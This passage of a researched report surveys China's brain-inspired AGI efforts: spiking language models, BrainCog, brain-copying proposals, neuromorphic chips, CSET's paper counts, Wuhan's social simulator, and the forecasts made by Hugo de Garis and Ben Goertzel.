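Spikes also allow a way of learning that, unlike backpropagation, needs no error signal from the network's output. Each connection changes based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. In 1998 Bi Guoqiang and Pu Muming showed that a connection grows stronger if the first neuron repeatedly fires just before the second, and weaker if the order is reversed. In the usual formula, the strengthening is proportional to e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the gap between the spikes. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives about 61 percent of the maximum strengthening and a gap of 60 gives 5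 percent.

But these networks are hard to train. A neuron that either fires or does not has no smooth slope for backpropagation to follow, so engineers substitute an artificial one. Each step also depends on the one before, which makes poor use of graphics chips, because their speed comes from doing many calculations at once.

### A language model with spikes

Xu Bo, who wants to improve or replace backpropagation, is one of the two supervisors of SpikingBrain, the Institute of Automation's attempt to build a large model with spiking neurons. Pan and colleagues made the first version from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They replaced its attention mechanism with ones that need less computation, trained it on about 150 billion more tokens and converted the signals inside it to spikes.

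They simplified the neuron to make this work at scale, removing the leak and collapsing the time steps so that each signal becomes a whole number, the count of spikes. On an ordinary chip the model calculates with these numbers, and only special hardware would spread them out again as pulses. The result is close to a standard way of compressing a model by rounding its numbers, and it gives up most of the timing that makes a spiking network distinctive.

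The 7-billion-parameter version scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2 for the Alibaba model it was built from. Its score was measured before the model was converted to spikes, which lowered its average on a set of tests by a further one or two points. A larger version with 76 billion parameters scored 73.6, still slightly below the 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

Pan and colleagues estimated that spikes would cut the energy for each basic calculation by 97.7 percent, from 1.5 picojoules in standard 16-bit arithmetic to 0.034. The lower figure is an average of 1.13 spikes multiplied by 0.03 picojoules for each addition. But many models already run in 8-bit arithmetic, which takes 0.23 picojoules, and compared with that the saving is 85 percent. Pan and colleagues say both figures assume idealised hardware.

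Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give a more conservative figure for their next version, *SpikingBrain2.0*. They designed a circuit for spiking arithmetic and simulated it in detail. In the simulation, it used 46 to 48 percent less power and took up 71 percent less area than an 8-bit circuit. Those savings would be valuable in a phone or a drone, but nobody had yet made the chip.

SpikingBrain2.0 was converted from another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B. Producing a text version and one that also handles images took little computing, under 7,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Given a prompt of 4 million tokens, SpikingBrain2.0 started answering in a tenth of the time the original took. It is faster because its attention layers process a few selected blocks of text in detail and compress the rest. Moonshot uses similar methods. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, the best version of SpikingBrain2.0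 scored 43, although it had been trained in part to imitate Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which scored 73.

The institute has therefore shown that it can reduce the computation a language model needs for long texts while keeping most of the model's ability. It trained the first SpikingBrain on hundreds of graphics chips from the Chinese company MetaX, which ran for more than two weeks without interruption. Being able to train on Chinese chips may matter more to China in the short run than the model's use of spikes. None of this work has produced a model closer to human level than the one the institute started from.

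Pu Muming has argued that AI most needs the brain's ability to rewire itself. In remarks published by the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017), he said that the brain rewires itself over decades, while AI's learning structure is static. He thought that rewiring might be the key to overcoming the limits of machine learning. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng makes a similar point when he says that models must learn on the job. SpikingBrain imitates the brain's efficiency, but its parameters stay fixed after training, like those of other language models.

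### BrainCog

Zeng Yi's group at the same institute stays closer to biology. *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source kit for building spiking networks. The kit includes several neuron models, from simple ones to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's detailed equations for real nerve cells, and learning rules like the one Bi and Pu found. Researchers combine these parts into circuits that correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain.

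Zeng and colleagues want the kit to serve both AI and neuroscience. For AI, they used it to play the video game *Flappy Bird*, make decisions for drones, compose music in different styles and reason about causes. Robots running a BrainCog model also passed a mirror test, in which each of several robots must recognise its own reflection. A robot can do this by finding the reflection that moves when it moves, so the test shows less about self-awareness than it would in an animal.

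In neuroscience, the researchers simulated how a fruit fly chooses between conflicting cues. They also built a model of working memory in the prefrontal cortex, then replaced its rodent neurons with human ones and left the wiring unchanged. The model then remembered images more accurately. They concluded that evolution had improved individual neurons as well as the brain's structure.

This last result suggests that the details of each cell matter too, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to get human intelligence from a wiring diagram. The AI demonstrations are also weak evidence of progress towards AGI, because each uses a separate circuit for one small task. The brain has areas for different jobs too, but it combines them. Zeng's team has built an engine called BORN to integrate the circuits. The team would need to show that a single system made from them can learn a task that none of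 them was built for.

Zeng and colleagues criticise an earlier brain model, SPAUN, on similar grounds. SPAUN has 2.5 million simulated neurons and can recognise images and answer questions, but they judge it unsuitable for the difficult tasks that deep learning handles.

### Building before understanding

BAAI's Huang Tiejun wants to copy the brain's structure. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) rejects the common view that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, arguing that this makes an engineering problem wait for a harder scientific one.

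Huang and colleagues distinguish the brain's structure from its functions. Nobody knows how neurons produce thought, but scientists can examine the neurons themselves. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, a huge but finite number. Huang and colleagues would map this network, build electronic parts that behave like neurons and connections, wire them up in the same way, and then train the machine until the brain's functions appear. They would seek to understand the brain last, using the machine to help study it. They point out that deep learning also worked before anyone could explain why.

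In 2019 they expected a detailed map of the human brain within 20 years, and hoped a machine with a similar structure and far greater performance would follow in about the same period. They based this partly on progress with smaller brains. A team had just imaged a whole fruit fly brain at nanometre scale in three days.

The weak point is the step from the map to a working machine. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the brain change it from moment to moment. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later nobody could derive all of the worm's behaviour from it. Huang and colleagues could argue that training would supply the missing strengths, but the machine would then depend on a good training method as well as a good copy, and finding such a method is the same problem other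 AI researchers are working on.

Other Chinese scientists have questioned the goal itself. In *Artificial brains and neuromorphic engineering*, Gu (2019) asked whether copying an entire human brain faithfully was necessary or feasible. Large language models have since made it look less necessary by learning to write, program and prove theorems without a brain's wiring.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that a brain-like machine might do things that no ordinary computer can. They say that a Turing machine cannot discover that the binary fraction 0.111… equals 1, whereas people can because they invented the idea of a limit. This is a poor example, since a proof-checking program can verify the equality from the definition of a limit. Their claim that spiking networks can do anything a Turing machine can is better supported, because they cite a proof. They leave open whether real spiking networks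 could do more.

### Brain-like chips

Huang and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time, even with simplified neurons, would take about 100 computers like Sunway TaihuLight, then China's fastest. One reason it would take so much computing power is that ordinary computers have to move data between separate memory and processors, while a brain stores and processes information in the same place.

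Beijing's science commission began funding brain-like computing in September 2015. The best-known result is Tsinghua University's Tianjic series of chips. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* describes how the computer science and neuroscience approaches to AGI needed incompatible machines. To solve this problem, the designers made Tianjic run both ordinary and spiking networks, so researchers can combine them.

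The second Tianjic chip, from 2017, had about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections. Ten million of these chips would be needed to match the number of connections in a human brain. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million connections, though Huang and colleagues say Tianjic was denser and faster.

Other Chinese chips have narrower uses. Zhejiang University and Hangzhou Dianzi University developed Darwin in 2015 for low-power devices. Peking University made an artificial retina that sends up to 40,000 pulses a second, about a thousand times the rate of a cell in a primate's eye, and can read writing on a spinning blade. Its design borrows from biology to make a better camera, but it doesn't bring AGI any closer.

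### Counting papers

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) is the most systematic attempt to measure this kind of work. William Hannas and three colleagues first searched in Chinese and English for research on a dozen supposed steps towards AGI, and found about 500 papers from 2018 to 2022.

The team then picked out the most interesting third of the papers. A paper needed three points to qualify. It got two if the team's subject expert thought it significant, and one each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. The team searched for other work by the same researchers and found about 130 more papers. After removing some that did not fit, they had 506.

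The team brought the total to 850 through further searches using the names of leading scientists from CSET's earlier research, the websites of Chinese AI institutes, funding codes and the programmes of two major conferences. It left out routine applied work, and also excluded many papers on recognising faces and emotions because the technology was old.

The team counted more than 2,000 authors and 370 Chinese institutions across the 850 papers. Sixty-six papers had links to the United States and 18 to Britain. The counts for all ten foreign locations add up to 122, so at most 14 percent of the papers had a foreign affiliation. Many of the American links were to UCLA, Zhu Songchun's former university.

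CSET concluded that China is actively researching general AI, that many people take part, that the work is concentrated in Beijing, and that foreign partners help but do not drive it. The paper count is fairly good evidence for the wide participation and the supporting role of foreign partners. It also shows that Chinese scientists work on all the topics on CSET's list.

CSET's check on its own method is less convincing than it looks. In 2022 its analysts had named 20 organisations that seemed to focus on AGI. Seventeen of them appeared in the new collection, averaging 25.2 papers, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET says this affirms the earlier selection. But the team had searched for scientists it already knew and looked through institutes' websites, which would raise the count for these organisations. The same problem affects its finding that the most prolific authors,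 including Zeng and Huang, were people it had already identified.

A larger problem is that CSET goes from claiming research to claiming progress. It writes in its summary that China is "actively researching" general AI, but in a later heading that China is "moving toward" it. The team would have needed to repeat the same search for several years to show progress. An earlier CSET study found 352 papers, but it used different topics and a different method, so the rise to 850 is weak evidence of progress. CSET also did not count American papers, so readers cannot tell whether 850 is a lot.

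Even a proper trend would measure only effort on the topics the team chose. A paper on recognising objects from five photographs counts as much as one that changes the whole field. The list of precursors also depends on a theory of how AGI will develop, and CSET acknowledges that modelling human thought may not be the quickest or most likely way to reach it. CSET's search did not focus on language models, which have produced most of the striking results since 2023. If language models lead to AGI, many of the 850 papers will turn out not to have been precursors to it.

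A better measure would be whether the ideas are adopted or succeed. The count would prove to have been an early sign of progress if developers of leading systems adopted methods from these papers, or if brain-inspired systems began to win on tests that anyone can enter. SpikingBrain's results are evidence against this so far, because the institute with the second-highest count built this brain-inspired model from a company's language model.

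### Why a mind might need a body and a society

Hannas and colleagues describe a second Chinese alternative, embodiment (具身), which is meant to give AI the contact with the world that Zhu finds missing in language models. An agent with a real or simulated body can act, observe the result and correct itself. If its values lead it to explore, it can also choose the experiments that would teach it most.

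Zhu Songchun and his colleagues extend the argument from the physical world to society. People learn much by interacting with others who have their own aims, and a city contains far more of these interactions than a laboratory flat. An AI connected to a whole city would learn from the results of its decisions and then make better ones. The Wuhan projects' developers hope that AGI will emerge from this cycle.

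The idea has support beyond Zhu's institute. Fudan University in Shanghai opened an institute for trustworthy embodied AI in 2025, to build AI that interacts with its environment, follows human values and keeps evolving. Alibaba's Wu Yongming, whom Hannas and colleagues quoted in their December 2025 study of embodied AI, takes a similar view.

It is easier to argue that interaction helps than that a body is necessary. People who have been severely paralysed since birth can still become highly intelligent, though they do see, hear and talk to others. Coding agents act and learn from the results without a body. The case for a body is strongest for skills like cooking or nursing, where a computer offers no good substitute for physical practice.

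Another problem with a simulated society is that an agent can learn from it only what its builders put in. Suppose a hypothetical city has a bus that 10,000 people a day take for 2 yuan, and it wants to predict the effect of raising the fare to 3 yuan. If the simulated residents are programmed so that 5 percent stop travelling, the simulator predicts that daily income will rise from 20,000 yuan to 28,500. If 30 percent of the real residents would stop, income would rise only to 21,000. However many times the agent ran the simulation, it would not discover the error unless the city raised the fare and fed the result back.

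### What Wuhan has built

Wuhan has become CSET's main example. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. Its aim was a general AI that was *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). Chinese officials normally use this phrase for technology that China can make and control without foreign suppliers, but Hannas and colleagues translate it as "autonomously controllable", which might suggest a machine that controls itself.

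The platform's centre is a computing facility that opened the same month with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ calculations a second. It hosts Zidong Taichu, the Institute of Automation's large model, and sells computing power to local organisations. By September 2024 its capacity had grown to 400 petaflops, and it served 300 companies and had helped to develop more than 200 applications. Users include a genetics institute that maps which genes are active in a tissue and a Wuhan University project that interprets satellite images.

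A capacity of 400 petaflops is modest for AGI research. Running at full capacity for a year, the centre could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, so it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold for the most powerful models in the 2023 US executive order. Local sources expected the whole city to have 30 exaflops in 2025, 75 times as much, which could in theory reach 10²⁶ in about 39 days. But that capacity is spread over many centres that also do other work, and the entire province had only just passed 10 exaflops in December 2024.

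Peking University's Wuhan institute, where Zhu is chief scientist, has developed a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), a three-dimensional virtual city filled with agents that have their own values and interact with one another. Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and Zhu presented version 1.0 at a forum that October. In March 2025 Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, described a virtual society of millions of people that could predict the long-term effects of different policies.

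Zhu says the simulator will let social scientists run experiments they could never repeat on real people. He also expects officials to use it to manage very large cities, monitor how crowds move and get early warnings of trouble. Hannas and colleagues fear it will become a tool of political control, with the Communist Party's priorities built in as the agents' values. Zhu denies that it is another "city brain", a system many Chinese cities use to combine data from cameras and public services. His intention may matter less than who uses it, since a government that censors opinions would be interested in a program that predicts how they spread.

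The evidence in the CSET brief ends in spring 2025, when the parts of the project were at very different stages. It does not show how much of the plan was in use in 2026.

| Part of the project | Position in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI computing centre | Running, with about 300 client companies |
| Zidong Taichu | Running, in version 3.0 |
| Social simulator | Version 1.0 presented; developers describe its abilities but give no results from use by a city |
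| Early warnings and crowd monitoring | Uses that Zhu expects |
| Extension to the rest of China | A stated ambition of the Wuhan institutes |
| AGI emerging from the city's data | A hope |

Hannas and colleagues tend to blur these stages. They write in their summary that the institutes are "deploying" a simulator that extends AI to all aspects of daily life, but Zhu spoke about its uses in the future tense. They also say that a guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirms state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote offers funding for realistic simulations with many agents but does not mention Wuhan. They call the document an "AGI guide", though the programme's official title refers to "explainable and generalizable" (可解释、可通用) AI methods.

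### Industrial policy under another name

A sceptic could explain most of what has happened in Wuhan as an inland city's effort to attract investment, without reference to AGI. The city government describes an "industry chain" with chips and computing at the bottom, large models in the middle and applications in factories, hospitals and schools at the top. Wuhan was already promoting technology businesses in 1987, when it opened the first of China's state-backed centres for technology start-ups. East Lake later became the country's second national innovation zone, after Zhongguancun in Beijing.

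Wuhan's large number of "AI enterprises" also fits this reading. A local trade association counted 995 in 2023, but Hannas and colleagues explain in a note that these firms use AI services rather than make AI. A local newspaper described companies buying computing power as they buy water, electricity and gas.

Hannas and colleagues link these services to AGI by arguing that the AI learns from the problems clients bring. That would require the clients' data and results to go back into training. The brief documents the services but doesn't show that this happens. If a genetics institute only rents computing time, for example, Zidong Taichu learns nothing from its work unless the institute shares its findings.

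The sceptical reading is less convincing for the simulator. A city that wanted only jobs and tax revenue would have little use for an expensive model of a million simulated residents, and Zhu was promoting agents with values long before Wuhan set up an institute for him. He and Wu Zhiqiang almost certainly see the simulator as a step towards AGI. City officials may be more interested in crowd control and in having a famous scientist in the development zone.

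It is also doubtful how far Wuhan's research offers an alternative to language models. Zidong Taichu is itself a large model. In February 2025 a Tsinghua team published AgentSociety, which uses language models to drive its simulated people. Hannas and colleagues regard it as a further development of the social simulator. A month later Zhu told a forum in Beijing that he had a "symbiosis" with large models. He compared them to the human subconscious, which supplies perception and memory, and said he wanted to build the structure for thinking and deciding on top of them.

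If that structure works, the simulator should be able to predict things that a language model alone cannot. Wuhan could test this by using it to predict the effects of a new bus fare or school timetable, publishing the prediction before the change, and comparing it afterwards with forecasts from an ordinary statistical model and a language model given the same data.

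## Western researchers who worked in China and what they predicted

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, moved to Wuhan University in 2006 to work on building an artificial brain, long before Zhu Songchun or the Institute of Automation started work in the city. He later ran the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University and retired in late 2010. Ben Goertzel, the American who popularised the term AGI, worked with him in Xiamen and later settled in Hong Kong. Both argued, more than a decade before DeepSeek existed, that China might be the first country to build human-level AI.

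### De Garis's earlier brain

Nason interviewed Hugo de Garis a year after de Garis moved to Wuhan (*Hugo de Garis*, 2007). By then de Garis had been trying to build artificial brains for about 15 years. At a laboratory in Japan in the 1990s, he aimed to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The laboratory paid for a special machine to evolve tens of thousands of small neural networks, which together would control a robot kitten. Only four of these machines were built, at $500,000 each. The work ended in 2001, when the Brussels laboratory he had moved to went bankrupt.

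By 2007 de Garis could buy an electronic board that did much the same job for $1,500, and he had about ten people in Wuhan working on a brain of 10,000 networks. His first Chinese grant was 3 million yuan (about $436,000) for the four years from 2008. In October 2008 de Garis, Zhou and colleagues gave a budget of 10.5 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the same four years in *The China-Brain Project*. The project had by then moved to Xiamen, and money from Fujian province probably explains most of the difference. They did not say whether the larger sum included the first grant.

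The budget was small for the aim. Spread over about 20 people and four years, it came to roughly 131,000 yuan (about $19,000) per person per year, including equipment. The robot they chose cost about $20,000.

### How the artificial brain was supposed to work

De Garis and colleagues defined an artificial brain as a network of neural networks. Each small network, or module, would do one simple job, such as recognising a particular face. They took the idea from Marvin Minsky, an American AI pioneer, who described the mind as a society of simple agents that are intelligent only together. De Garis's team wanted their artificial brain to have 10,000 to 50,000 modules.

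They did not train the modules with backpropagation. They used a process modelled on evolution:

1. A program creates a population of networks with random connections.
2. It tests each network on the task and gives it a score.
3. It keeps the better ones and makes copies with small random changes.
4. It repeats this until one network does the task well.

Suppose a face detector should output 1 for a photograph of Li and −1 for a photograph of anyone else. One network outputs 0.6 for Li and 0.1 for a stranger, so its squared error is 0.4² + 1.1² = 1.37. An altered copy outputs 0.5 and −0.4, for an error of 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. The copy's output is slightly further from the target for Li but much closer for the stranger, so the copy survives.

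Pictures made this difficult, because a small colour image of 60 by 60 pixels has 10,800 values, and each needs its own input neuron. Fully connecting those neurons in a single module takes about 117 million connections. The Xiamen team therefore designed a partially connected network called Parcone. Each neuron has a list of the neurons it connects to and the strength of each connection, and the random changes can add or remove connections as well as alter their strength.

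Human "brain architects" would then decide which modules the brain needed and how to connect them, specifying, for example, that the output of module 2849 should go to the second input of module 9361. A program called IMSI would store these instructions in tables and pass signals between the modules, fast enough for every neuron to produce 25 signals a second. The team tested the speed with dummy modules of about 1,000 connections each and found that an ordinary PC could handle tens of thousands of them. A brain with 50,000 modules of that size would have only 50 million connections, one for every two million in a human brain.

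The artificial brain controlled NAO, a French robot 58 centimetres tall that could walk and talk. De Garis had also planned to evolve networks for its 25 motors, but the manufacturer's motion software worked so well that the team used it instead.

The most ambitious part of the plan was the hardware team's hope of evolving a module in about a second, using three boards of FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. If none of a robot's detectors responded to an unfamiliar object, the robot would evolve a new one on the spot. This would have been a form of continual learning, and the robot would not forget what it knew because its old modules would stay the same. But a new detector would be of no use until the architects connected it to the robot's behaviour.

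### What the team built

After six months the Parcone program worked. The team photographed six people from five angles each. They evolved a detector for one person using three photographs of that person and three of each of two other people, and it responded strongly to the remaining photographs of that person. They also evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time, and a face detector rejected shoes about as often.

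That is a reasonable result for one detector, but it would cause trouble in a brain with thousands. If 1,000 detectors each responded to 5 percent of the objects they should reject, any object would set off about 50 false alarms. The modules would have to be far more accurate, or other modules would have to resolve the conflicts. The six-month results did not include a test of several modules working together.

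Nearly everything else was still to come. The team planned to write IMSI in November 2008 and then test a "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules. Goertzel and Shi Xiaodong, a Xiamen professor, were to give the robot simple spoken commands by March 2009. The dean, Zhou Changle, who liked to call the whole effort the Conscious Robot Project, also led a "consciousness team" whose aims were still under discussion.

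In the summer of 2009 Goertzel showed the laboratory's robot to Chinese university officials. *Singularity or Bust* (Danaylov, 2013) describes a documentary of the same name that the film-maker Raj Dye shot with Goertzel and de Garis in Hong Kong and Xiamen that summer. The group also surveyed other people's brain simulations in *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I* (de Garis, Chen and colleagues, 2010).

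The Chinese brain made less visible progress. In *The China Brain Project*, de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011) reported that they now evolved modules in a few seconds on a Tesla computer, which uses Nvidia's graphics chips, but still wrote that the brain would "eventually" contain thousands of pattern recognisers. They may have written this well before it was published, so it does not settle how far the laboratory got. But de Garis had retired a year before the four years ended, and in 2012 Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* introduced him as the laboratory's former director, who "was building" China's first artificial brain.

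The project's measure of success was far below AGI. By the end of 2011, de Garis and colleagues wanted a casual observer to feel that the robot "has a brain behind it". They added that they hoped to impress people enough to keep the funding.

The Xiamen project was separate from the national brain-science programme, which English-language writers also call the China Brain Project. CSET's *China AI-Brain Research* dates the nationwide effort to merge AI with human intelligence to 2016, more than five years after de Garis retired. The national programme involves dozens of institutes and studies real brains. De Garis had one university laboratory with provincial funding, and his modules borrowed little from biology beyond the idea of a neuron. Researchers from Beijing set up the later AGI work in Wuhan, which did not grow out of his time there.

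### Why de Garis expected China to lead

De Garis's case for China was mostly economic. In 2007 China had 1.3 billion people and an economy growing at 10 percent a year, compared with 300 million and 3 percent in the United States. He thought American professors spent too much energy chasing grants, of which their universities took 40 to 60 percent for overheads. He predicted that they would leave if China offered better salaries and less grant-chasing.

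He attached a condition based on his years in Japan, which had attracted many Western researchers in the 1990s but failed to keep them. China would have to make foreigners want to stay, and he told Nason that they would not come in large numbers until it had high salaries, free speech and democratic institutions. He expected China to become a democracy within 10 to 15 years, because about 120 of the world's 200 countries were already democracies and the number was rising. He predicted that a "brain drain to China" would then accelerate from about 2017.

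In the six-month report, de Garis also predicted that artificial brains would be the world's biggest industry by about 2030, because every household would want a robot that could clean, babysit and walk the dog. He argued that China should aim to dominate this industry and that within five to ten years it should have a Chinese Artificial Brain Administration, modelled on NASA, with thousands of scientists and engineers. He wrote that the most powerful people in Chinese AI supported a plan to put a long-term strategy to two ministers, though he did not name them.

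Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, passed on a message from that year's AGI conference that American AI programmes might move to China because of the recession. This reminded a reader, David Crookes, of a book about Japan's national AI project. The book had made him envy the Japanese when he was a teenager, because they were going to build the first thinking computers. He wondered which rising power he would be reading about in another 25 years.

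### The war over artilects

De Garis was optimistic about China but also predicted that the technology would kill billions of people. He calls godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thinks people will fight over whether to build them.

De Garis expects two main camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and regard doing so as humanity's destiny, while Terrans fear that artilects would treat people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgists, would try to avoid the choice by turning themselves into artilects. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed, because after that they would be bound to lose. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis expects the resulting war, fought with late 21st-century weapons, to cause what he calls "gigadeath".

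De Garis was building an artificial brain all the same. When Bayley asked him about this in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he replied that it would be tragic to freeze human development at its "puny present level". He told Nason that a committed Cosmist cares more about creating artilects than about the survival of the human species.

The argument about striking first is serious and resembles the logic of preventive war between states. De Garis's death toll is less convincing. He gets it by extending a graph of deaths in major wars over two centuries, but the graph peaks with the two world wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to the second. He also says that most people feel roughly equal awe and terror at artilects. People with such mixed feelings seem at least as likely to compromise as to fight.

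The dispute de Garis predicted has begun in a milder form. In *AGI: will it kill us or save us?*, John Koetsier mentions an open letter from more than 800 business and technology leaders calling for a pause on superintelligence until there was public consensus and a way to do it safely. De Garis predicted the war for the second half of the century, so nobody can check that part yet.

### Goertzel and the Xiamen summer school

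Goertzel spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to find out whether de Garis was right about it. He also organised the First AGI Summer School at de Garis's laboratory in Xiamen. It had two weeks of lectures and a week of practical work on OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI system. Pei Wang, who had proposed the Chinese term for AGI, lectured there, as did the German researcher Joscha Bach. Fewer students came than Goertzel had hoped, and most were from Xiamen and other universities in the province.

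He found the students excellent at mathematics and very well informed about computer science, but short of practical programming experience and knowledge outside their subject. They were also less sceptical about human-level AI than Americans. They did not think it was close, but they did not share the common Western certainty that it was impossible or extremely hard.

On 26 July he published *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), in which he set out the reasons on each side.

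| In China's favour | Against it |
|---|---|
| The economy was growing in a world recession | University courses were narrow, while AGI draws on many subjects |
| Students and researchers worked long hours | There was little experience of managing complex, fast-changing software projects |
| Teaching in mathematics and algorithms was strong | Junior people often did not feel free to offer ideas or criticise their seniors |
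| The state wanted advanced technology for practical use and for prestige | Limits on travel and the internet cut researchers off from colleagues abroad |
| Funders had no grudge against AI left over from earlier disappointments | |
| The central government could move huge resources quickly | |
| Skilled labour was cheap | |

Goertzel thought foreign experts could fix most of the problems in the right-hand column. They knew how to run informal research groups, they would bring contacts, and Chinese universities gave foreigners more freedom to break with custom than local staff had. He concluded that China might overtake everyone else if it attracted enough of them. He predicted that if China did not take the lead, it would be because it had failed to recruit and keep them.

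He acknowledged that it might fail because salaries were low by international standards, researchers' families might not want to move, and some researchers would worry about their careers. Censorship put others off, and most Chinese internet users could not read the essay because the government blocked the site that hosted it.

### Goertzel on China after 2009

Goertzel had been considering spending a semester a year in China. By June 2011 he was a research professor at a provincial key laboratory in Xiamen, but his main project was at Hong Kong Polytechnic University (Dambrot, 2011, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*). The Hong Kong government and his own company were jointly funding two years of work on an OpenCog character for a video game. The character could build towers and ladders in a world of blocks, like the one in *Minecraft*, so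 the programmers would not have to simulate sand or Play-Doh. Goertzel hoped that a game company would eventually bring it to millions of players, who would teach it.

Goertzel's approach was closer to Zhu's later virtual child than to de Garis's artificial brain. He told Dambrot that he did not base his designs on neuroscience, because too little was known about how the brain works.

When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in 2025, Goertzel wrote in TechRadar's *DeepSeek and the coming AI Cambrian explosion* that after a decade in China he was not very surprised. He called R1 a large gain in efficiency, like those China had achieved before with Western inventions. He did not think it was a breakthrough towards AGI or a sign that the centre of AI innovation had moved. This was a more modest view of China than he held in 2009, when he imagined the country leaping ahead with new ideas. One would also expect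 this view from someone who thinks AGI needs more than language models and is building an alternative.

In late 2025, Ben Goertzel told Koetsier that four contenders could build AGI first: China's government and large companies together, the American government, American technology companies, and an open, decentralised network like his own. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he gave 2029 as his best estimate for AGI. He said that China "may have a Beijing project for AGI" in which government and industry work closely, and that he feared an arms race between an AI controlled by Donald Trump and one controlled by Xi Jinping. He also thought that his own group could build AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government.

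Goertzel offered Shapira no evidence for a single Beijing project, and the state's money goes to several rival routes.

### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Who and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot brain with tens of thousands of modules by the end of 2011 | De Garis, 2008 | Still a plan in the team's 2011 chapter |
| National "key lab" status for the Xiamen laboratory in about three years | De Garis, 2008, as a hope | Still a provincial key laboratory in June 2011 |
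| A NASA-like agency for artificial brains within 5 to 10 years | De Garis, 2008, as a hope | Did not happen |
| Democracy in China within 10 to 15 years | De Garis, 2007 | Did not happen |
| A brain drain to China from about 2017 | De Garis, 2007 | Came later, and for other reasons |
| Artificial brains the world's biggest industry by about 2030, thanks to home robots | De Garis, 2008 | AI is a huge industry, but home robots are a small part of it |
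| China leads if it recruits enough foreign experts, and otherwise does not | Goertzel, 2009 | China came close to the lead without them |
| Human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try" | Goertzel, about 2007 | Did not happen; he says nobody tried |
| AGI in about 2029 | Goertzel, 2026 | Open |
| A war over artilects after 2050 | De Garis, 2007 | Open |

MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported in 2019 on authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The number who had taken their first degree in China rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, a quarter of the total. But China was struggling to keep these researchers, so two years into the brain drain to China that de Garis had predicted, they were still largely moving the other way.

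Growing numbers of leading scientists have since left the West for Chinese institutions, according to a late 2024 South China Morning Post report reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese Scientists Have No Choice But To Leave US, Top Mathematician Says*. One was the mathematician Yau Shing-Tung, who left Harvard for Tsinghua in 2022. De Garis had expected Americans to move for money and freedom from grant applications, whereas Yau was talking about ethnic Chinese scientists and blamed their departure on American suspicion of them. Several current leaders of Chinese AI, including Zhu, also returned from the United States.

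Both men were right about the general direction of Chinese AI but wrong about what it depended on. They thought China needed large numbers of foreigners, and de Garis thought it needed democracy to attract them. China has neither, yet its best models are close enough to the American ones to worry US officials. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, never studied abroad.

Neither of them listed the main obstacle, access to advanced chips, among China's problems, although the Xiamen laboratory was running on Nvidia hardware by 2011. Goertzel's worry about hierarchy has held up better. In January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu was still complaining that researchers in China preferred safe problems to untested ideas.

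### How far to trust them

Both men had something to gain from the views they expressed. De Garis was proposing a national agency to build the kind of brain he was already building. Goertzel admitted that he was discussing research money with Chinese universities when he wrote his essay. Both also said China's success depended on hiring more people like themselves, and that part of their forecasts failed.

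De Garis's record should have made readers cautious even in 2008, since his billion-neuron brain was already seven years late. Goertzel's forecasts are harder to fault because many are conditional. When Shapira reminded him of his old ten-year forecast, he replied that the world had not really tried until ChatGPT. That may be true, but almost no outcome could disprove a forecast with such a loose condition. He also has a new interest in the debate, since his decentralised network, which has its own cryptocurrency token, looks more attractive if the alternatives are Xi's AI and Trump's.

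Neither researcher was well placed to know what the central government wanted, because they dealt with universities and provincial funders, and Goertzel found even those talks confusing. Their firsthand observations are more reliable, particularly those that did not help their case. For example, Goertzel reported a low turnout at his own summer school, which he had no reason to invent.

In 2009 he was surprised by how much the Xiamen students knew about neural networks and computer vision, and how little they had learned about building AI from logic, which American courses emphasised. He did not include this among China's advantages, but it was more important than he realised. Three years later a neural network won the main international image recognition contest by a wide margin, and nearly all the leading AI systems since then have used neural networks.

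## When Chinese researchers expect human-level AI

Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel were foreigners working in China when they made their forecasts. The evidence on what Chinese researchers themselves expect seems contradictory. In surveys of AI researchers, those who studied in Asia have given earlier dates than those who studied in North America. But the heads of Chinese AI companies tend to give later dates in public than their American counterparts, or no date at all.

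### How a survey produces a date

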